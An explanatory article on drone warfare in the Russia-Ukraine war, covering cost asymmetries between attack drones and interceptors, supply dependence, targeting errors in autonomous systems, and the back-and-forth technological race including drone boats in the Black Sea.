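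Defence can cost far more than attack. According to Kasapoğlu, Russia's Shahed attack drones cost $20,000 to $30,000 each, while the most expensive Western interceptor missile costs about $3.7 million, enough to buy at least 120 Shaheds. In May 2026 Russia launched more than 8,000 attack drones and decoys, about twice as many as a year earlier. In the salvo model, a slightly larger attack can get many more drones through once defences are at their limit. If a city's defences can stop 300 drones a night, raising an attack from 320 drones to 352 increases the number that get through from 20 to 52. Ukraine's defences include cheap interceptor drones, which could bring the cost of defence much closer to the cost of attack.

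Both sides also depend on supplies. Nearly all the drones in the war contain Chinese parts or materials, so a decision in Beijing could reduce production more than any improvement in software could raise it. At the front, Russia has attacked Ukrainian supply routes with drones since early 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War. A unit gains nothing from better drones if its ammunition and batteries don't arrive.

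Targeting errors could reduce or reverse the gain from removing human approval. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 vehicles in an area are military and the rest are civilian, and software correctly classifies 95% of each type. It would identify about 48 military vehicles and 48 civilian ones as targets. A person who checks each target slows the attack but could prevent many civilian deaths and keep the army from wasting half its drones. CSIS reports that decoys and camouflage force developers to retrain their software frequently, and that fog, snow and dense cities make recognition harder.

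Terrain matters even more for ground vehicles, which have to cross mud, craters and rubble. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (December 2026) described what it called the world's first combat mission by an AI-controlled ground vehicle. Soldiers already operate thousands of ground vehicles by remote control.

### How quickly the opponent adapts

CSIS found in 2025 that an enemy could copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encrypted software would take longer to copy, which would protect Ukraine's lead. That protection is limited because Russia has also developed its own software. In 2025, Ukrainian intelligence described a Russian drone that appeared to choose targets by itself. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026, and that it began work on the technology in 2023.

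The advantage has moved back and forth. Watling found in 2025 that Russia had reduced Ukraine's advantage by copying its drone tactics. By the following spring, Ukraine seemed to be ahead again. In December, Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reported a Russian improvement that Ukrainian jamming had failed to prevent. This looks more like two sides repeatedly overtaking each other than a lead that compounds, though even a lead of a few months could let an army take ground or destroy something its enemy can't replace.

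Ukraine's explosive drone boats helped destroy or damage roughly 30% of the naval forces centred on Russia's Black Sea Fleet, by Kasapoğlu's estimate. New warships take years to build, and since 2022 Turkey has kept Russia from bringing in ships from its other fleets. Russia has therefore been unable to replace these losses, although it has replaced its losses on land. People steered the boats by satellite link throughout their missions, and Kasapoğlu argues that this let Ukraine use them in combat sooner than it could have fielded fully autonomous boats.
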